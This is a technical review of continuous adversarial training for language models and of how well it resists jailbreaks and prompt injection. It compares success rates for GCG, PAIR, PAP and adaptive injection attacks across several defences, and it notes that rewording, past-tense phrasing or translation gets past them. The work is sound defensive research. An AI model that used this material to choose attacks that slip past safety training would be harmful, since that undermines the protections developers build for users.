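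Training can't test every combination of pieces to switch off, so it tests only some. An earlier method, SPD, picked combinations at random, while VPD searches for the ones that do the most damage. Suppose 100 supposedly unnecessary pieces each shift the output by one unit, half of them up and half down. Switching off a random selection typically moves the output by about 5 units, because most of the shifts cancel, but switching off only the pieces that push it up moves it by 50. A decomposition that passes the random test can therefore still be wrong, just as a model that resists a weak attack can still be vulnerable.

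Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million weights. They report that earlier work applying SPD to language models hadn't measured how well the output holds up under adversarially chosen ablations.

Searches of this kind are good candidates for reuse because the pieces are the same for every input. PGD could carry one perturbation from batch to batch and improve it with a few steps each time, whereas an embedding perturbation fits only the prompt it was made for. But the model would adapt to a reused perturbation during training, so a low loss against it might not mean that the model is robust. The developer would need to check with a longer attack started from scratch.

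## Whether low training loss means robustness: tests with stronger attacks

A model can reach a low training loss and still fail against a real attacker for two reasons. The inner attack may stop too early and miss worse perturbations inside its own radius, which leaves an inner gap that more attack steps can close. The radius may also exclude the inputs that attackers use, in which case more steps won't help because the search stays inside the radius.

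CAT and CAPO cover a narrow set of inputs by design. Their attack changes the embeddings of the prompt's own tokens and never adds a token, so no radius contains a longer prompt. GCG adds twenty tokens, and rewording a request usually changes its length. Swapping a single token also tends to move the prompt outside the radius. If embeddings have an average length of 1 and two tokens point in unrelated directions, they are about 1.41 apart, which is 28 times the radius of 0.05 used for Mistral. Any resistance to text attacks therefore has to carry over from inputs inside the radius to inputs outside it.

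A longer attack with several random starts inside the same radius can distinguish the two problems. If it makes the harmful answer much more likely than the training attack did, the training attack's search was weak. A text attack alone can't distinguish them, because a model with either problem could fail it.

| Longer attack inside the radius | Attack written in text | Most likely explanation |
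|---|---|---|
| Finds much worse perturbations | Succeeds | Weak search, possibly with narrow coverage as well |
| Finds much worse perturbations | Fails | Weak search, which this text attack didn't exploit |
| Finds nothing much worse | Succeeds | Narrow coverage |
| Finds nothing much worse | Fails | No weakness that these two attacks can find |

### Evidence that embedding attacks predict text attacks

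Xhonneux and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that low training loss indicates robustness. On Gemma models trained with CAPO, they found a correlation of r = 0.99 (p = 0.0075) between the loss under the continuous attack and the loss under GCG. They conclude that continuous adversarial training can be a reliable proxy for training on discrete attacks.

An r of 0.99 and a p of 0.0075 are consistent only if the correlation was computed from four data points. With four points, p is exactly 1 − r, so a p of 0.0075 gives r = 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99. With three points and the same rounded r, p would be above 0.06, and with five it would be about 0.002 or less. For four points, a rough 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 0.68 to nearly 1, and a single model far from the others could produce most of the correlation.

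A high correlation also doesn't rule out a weak search. If the embedding attack fell short by the same amount on every model, r would stay the same, because adding a constant to one variable doesn't affect a correlation. GCG also uses the model's gradients, so a defect that weakens the embedding attack could weaken GCG too.

Xhonneux and colleagues also attacked their finished models with no limit on the perturbation. The loss on the harmful answer fell to zero for every model, and they conclude that gradient masking is not a problem. This is good evidence that an attacker can still follow the gradients to a harmful answer somewhere. But a model with catastrophic overfitting would also pass this check, because multi-step attacks break it easily. The perturbation can also go far outside the training radius, so the check shows little about how well a ten-step attack searches within that radius.

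In a third test, they kept the attack inside the training radius, and the adversarially trained models resisted it better than the originals. They attacked the original models at a radius of 0.05, no larger than the radius for any trained model, so the comparison didn't favour the trained models. The test shows that training improved robustness within the radius, but not how close the training attack came to the true maximum.

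*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt et al., 2025) tested whether quick attacks predict the results of slow ones on 33 models, including several trained with CAT or CAPO. The slow test combined six attacks, which together tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. It took about 29 minutes per request on an H100 GPU, compared with about five seconds for an embedding attack and one second for sending the request unchanged.

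Across model families, sending requests unchanged gave the ranking closest to that of the compute-intensive test, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The other two quick tests had lower correlations, 0.90 for an attack that writes the first words of the model's answer and 0.79 for an embedding attack. The headline figure of 0.94 therefore doesn't support embedding attacks in particular, although they gave a better straight-line fit than unchanged requests.

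A test can also rank models well but miss a high absolute risk. Unchanged requests succeeded less than 5% of the time on most models, and the exceptions were models that the six attacks broke almost every time. Quick tests can therefore help a developer choose between two models, but a low success rate on a quick test doesn't mean a model is safe.

### Attacks that the radius doesn't contain

*MIXAT* tested models on 40 harmful requests in seven ways: the unchanged request, GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, human-written jailbreak templates, and PAP, which rewords a request using persuasion techniques. Against the CAT models trained for that paper, GCG succeeded on 5% to 12.5% of requests, but at least one of the seven tests succeeded on 67.5% to 92.5%.

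| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | TAP | PAP | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | R2D2 | 0% | 7.5% | 15% | 65% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr | CAT | 12.5% | 55% | 27.5% | 25% | 67.5% |
| Zephyr | MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 7.5% | 70% | 47.5% | 30% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 22.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | CAT | 5% | 72.5% | 62.5% | 30% | 92.5% |
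| Qwen 2.5 14B | MixAT | 5% | 7.5% | 5% | 0% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | CAT | 12.5% | 65% | 40% | 27.5% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | MixAT | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% | 7.5% |

Adding attacks can only raise the figures in the last column, but that isn't the main reason the CAT figures are so high. On Llama 3, PAIR alone broke 28 of the 33 requests that any test broke. Xhonneux and colleagues found a similar gap between PAIR and other attacks. In their tests, training Mistral with CAT lowered GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5% and AutoDAN's from 65% to 0%, but PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%.

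R2D2 has the same weakness, although it trains on text. GCG, the attack it trains against, succeeded on none of the requests, while PAP succeeded on 65%. The Zephyr model trained only on reworded requests showed the reverse, with PAP succeeding on 2.5% and GCG on 55%. Each defence held up best against attacks like the ones it trained on, which suggests that its protection is narrow.

MixAT's results support this explanation. It centres about half of its perturbations on reworded requests, which moves the allowed region to inputs that CAT never reaches. In a comparison of the resulting embeddings, these combined attacks were the least similar to the original request. PAIR's success rate then fell by at least 55 points on all four models, although PAIR was not used in training.

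A variant called DualAT helps explain MixAT's gain over CAT. It trains on reworded requests in some batches and on perturbed plain requests in others, but never perturbs the reworded requests. On Zephyr, at least one attack succeeded on 27 of 40 requests against CAT, 9 against DualAT and 6 against MixAT. On Llama 3 the counts were 33, 15 and 10. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on both kinds of input. The further gain from perturbing the reworded requests is too small to separate from chance with 40 requests.

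These results don't rule out a weak search. The team didn't compare different numbers of attack steps or run a longer attack inside the radius, so CAT may have both problems. A reworded request may also be a better starting point for a short search, in which case some of MixAT's gain would come from the search itself. GCG succeeded more often on Llama 3 after MixAT (22.5%) than after CAT (7.5%), so wider coverage of reworded requests didn't help against every attack.

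Simpler changes to a request can also get past these defences. When Xhonneux and colleagues reworded their test requests more politely, the CAT version of Mistral complied with 15% of them. The true rate may be higher, because the automatic judge sometimes marked harmful answers as safe. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that putting a request in the past tense or translating it still works against adversarially trained models. They argue that training lowers the adversarial loss on its own examples but covers too little of the range of possible prompts. Their method uses a second language model to generate varied prompts and answers, then runs continuous adversarial training on them. They report much higher robustness than earlier methods.

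### Newer variants and the attacks used to test them

In 2026, two papers changed CAT's training objective but kept its inner attack unchanged. Fu and Wang added their regulariser, which penalises variation among the singular values of the embedding matrix. They tested six models against six attacks on 100 harmful requests, tried each attack prompt five times, and averaged the results. The table shows the results for two of the attacks and how often a judge preferred each model's answers to a reference model's.

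| Model | GCG: CAT | GCG: with regulariser | PAIR: CAT | PAIR: with regulariser | Answers preferred: CAT | Answers preferred: with regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 7.8% | 16.0% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 12.2% | 16.2% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 4.6% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
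| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.6% | 16.8% | 15.2% | 13.6% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 18.0% | 16.0% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Across the 36 combinations of model and attack, the regulariser lowered the attack success rate in 18, raised it in 13 and left it unchanged in five. The clearest gain was on Llama 2, where all six attacks succeeded less often and the model lost almost no usefulness. On Vicuna, all six attacks succeeded more often, but the model became much more useful.

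The comparison doesn't isolate the regulariser's effect, because Fu and Wang also cut the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1 when they added it. A smaller weight would by itself make a model more useful and less robust, which is what happened on Vicuna and Mistral. The results also look noisy. When Fu and Wang varied the strength of the regulariser on Vicuna, GCG's success rate moved between 12% and 30% with no clear trend.

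PAIR succeeded far less often against CAT on Mistral in Fu and Wang's tests (12.2%) than in the earlier tests by Xhonneux and colleagues (77.5%). Part of the difference comes from the test, since PAIR also did worse against the original model in Fu and Wang's experiment (56% compared with 90%). Fu and Wang also used a newer version of Mistral and averaged over five tries. Their CAT model had lost much of its usefulness too, and a model that gives poor answers to everything will also give fewer harmful ones. Robustness figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how strong the test attack was and how useful the model remained.

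Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN, which gives harder training examples more weight, against four attacks. Compared with CAPO, one version cut the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% on Mistral and from 22.6% to 12.1% on Zephyr. The gains over CAT were smaller, for example from 10% to about 5.7% on Mistral. On Llama 3, another version cut attack success to 0%, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 100% to 65%.

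Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN against four attacks, namely unchanged requests, human-written templates, AutoDAN and GCG. In the *MIXAT* team's tests, these were the attacks that CAT already resisted. They succeeded 3.1% of the time on average against the CAT version of Llama 3, while at least one of the seven tests succeeded on 82.5% of requests. Zhang and colleagues didn't test WARDEN against PAIR, TAP or PAP, so it isn't clear from their averages whether reweighting helps against the attacks that CAT resists least. They acknowledge that emphasising hard examples doesn't guarantee robustness to very different attacks. Reweighting also can't add prompts that the training set lacks.

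### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Prompt injection gives the clearest case of a misleading signal. *SecPO* compares its models with Meta-SecAlign, the earlier defence that trains only on fixed injection templates. On a Llama model with this defence, the fixed attack had a success rate of 1.8%, even when success meant that any of its six injections worked. The Genetic attack, with up to 800 attempts, had a success rate of 89.1%.

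| Model and defence | Fixed test | Genetic, 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no defence | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama, Meta-SecAlign | 1.8% | 89.1% |
| Llama, searched injections and SecPO loss | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Qwen 27B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.9% | 93.7% |
| Qwen 27B, stored injections and SecPO loss | 1.8% | 13.3% |

The two Llama defences score 1.8% and 1.4% on the fixed test, so a developer who ran only that test would have little reason to prefer either. Under the adaptive attack, their scores differ by 77 points.

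The larger number of attempts could explain much of this gap. If each of the six fixed injections worked independently on 0.3% of examples, together they would break about 1.8%, and 800 attempts at the same rate would break about 91%. But PISmith, which first trains an attacker model against the defended model on other examples, broke 95.1% of examples with ten attempts each, while ten attempts at the 0.3% rate would break about 3%. So the adaptive injections were also much more effective than the fixed ones.

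A defense can greatly reduce the attack success rate in the fixed test but barely help against an adaptive attack. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI agents, Meta-SecAlign cut the attack success rate on Qwen from 26.9% to 2.2% in the fixed test. Under the Genetic attack on 80 of those cases, it cut the number broken only from 65 to 63. The model trained with stored injections and the SecPO loss failed on seven.

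A prompt injection can be any text, with no radius to limit it, so it is hard to tell whether the inner attack searched too weakly or covered too few kinds of injection. Training on fixed templates amounts to running an inner attack with no steps.

### Risk as a function of the attacker's compute

A single success rate also hides how much work the attacker did. If one model complies at once and another holds out for nine attempts before complying on the tenth, both score 100% after ten attempts. *Risk Under Pressure* proposes compute-aware evaluation, which measures the attacker's effort in arithmetic operations and plots the risk against it. For N harmful requests and a limit of λ attempts, the risk is

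$$\hat{R}(\lambda)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{attack } i \text{ succeeds within } \lambda \text{ attempts}\big]$$

The horizontal axis shows the average number of operations spent per request up to that limit. The count includes running the target model, computing gradients, running any model that writes the attacks, and judging the answers. The curve shows the compute at which the attack first succeeds on half the requests. If it never does, the paper records this figure as infinite.

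The researchers compared GCG, PAIR and a simple attack that wraps the request in a ready-made template. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion weights in Qwen 2.5 models multiplied the compute needed for 50% risk by 20 for GCG, but by only 2.8 for the templates. After ten attempts, the templates still succeeded against the larger model on 94% of requests.

A test on a Qwen 3 model gives further evidence of narrow coverage. After safety training on adversarial prompts written in ordinary language, the model was more robust to PAIR, which writes readable attacks, but less robust to GCG, which produces strings of odd characters. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%.

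The paper's absolute compute figures need caution. Its formula implies that judging one answer takes about 32 trillion operations, because the judge has eight billion weights and reads about 2,000 tokens. Yet the templates reportedly reached 50% risk on the smallest model after 8.2 trillion operations, less than a single attempt should take. The success rates don't depend on the operation count, but the compute ratios might.

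The curves also stop at only ten attempts, which for GCG is a fiftieth of the usual 500 steps, and none of the attacks adapted to a particular defence. The researchers didn't test any model trained with embedding attacks, so their curves don't show how robust CAT or CAPO models remain as an attacker makes more attempts.

An attacker can also use more compute by sampling several answers to each request. *MIXAT* tested this by drawing ten answers per request from a MixAT model while varying the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. As temperature rose, the average attack success rate barely changed, but the chance that at least one of the ten answers was harmful increased.

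### A check during training

A developer can apply the same idea inside the training radius by comparing the training attack with one that uses far more compute. This requires a few checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) and a fixed set of harmful prompts that training doesn't use.

1. At each checkpoint, run the training attack with its usual number of steps, step size and radius, and record the loss on the harmful answer.
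2. Run a longer attack in the same radius, for example 50 steps from each of five starting points, and keep the lowest loss for each prompt.
3. Compare the two losses and track the difference from one checkpoint to the next.

The full training loss would be a poor choice for this comparison, because CAT clamps part of it and a stronger attack can sometimes lower CAPO's loss. The longer attack could take steps of a tenth of the radius, which would let it reach the edge in ten steps and use the rest to improve the perturbation's direction. One start should be at zero, as in Fu and Wang's attack. The random starts need to vary in length, because a point drawn uniformly from a ball in 4,096 dimensions almost always lies near its edge.

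If the training attack leaves the harmful answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance (a loss of 6.9) and the longer attack raises it to one in two (a loss of 0.7), the training attack was weak and the low training loss was misleading. If the gap between the two losses grows while the training loss improves, the model is probably learning to defeat the short attack, as image classifiers do in catastrophic overfitting. If both attacks end near 6.9 at every checkpoint but PAIR still succeeds, the developer should widen the training data before adding attack steps.

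A small difference between the two attacks doesn't prove that the search is good, because misleading gradients could make both attacks fail. A developer can check for this by also starting attacks from perturbations found on an earlier checkpoint. If an old perturbation does more damage than a fresh attack, the current gradients are misleading.

On 40 prompts, the check takes about 21,000 model passes per checkpoint. Running it at five checkpoints would add 44% to the passes in Xhonneux and colleagues' CAT run, or about 9% with only eight prompts. A full GCG test on the same 40 prompts takes about 500 times as many passes as the check does at one checkpoint.

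No published study of continuous adversarial training appears to have reported this check in full. Xhonneux and colleagues attacked finished models inside the training radius and compared them with the original models, but didn't measure the gap between a short and a long attack at successive checkpoints. Beyer and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model after different amounts of training, including 75, 150 and 225 steps of CAPO, and compared quick attacks with a more compute-intensive set of text attacks. That comparison helps a developer choose the most robust checkpoint, but it can't show whether a remaining weakness comes from a weak search or from narrow coverage.
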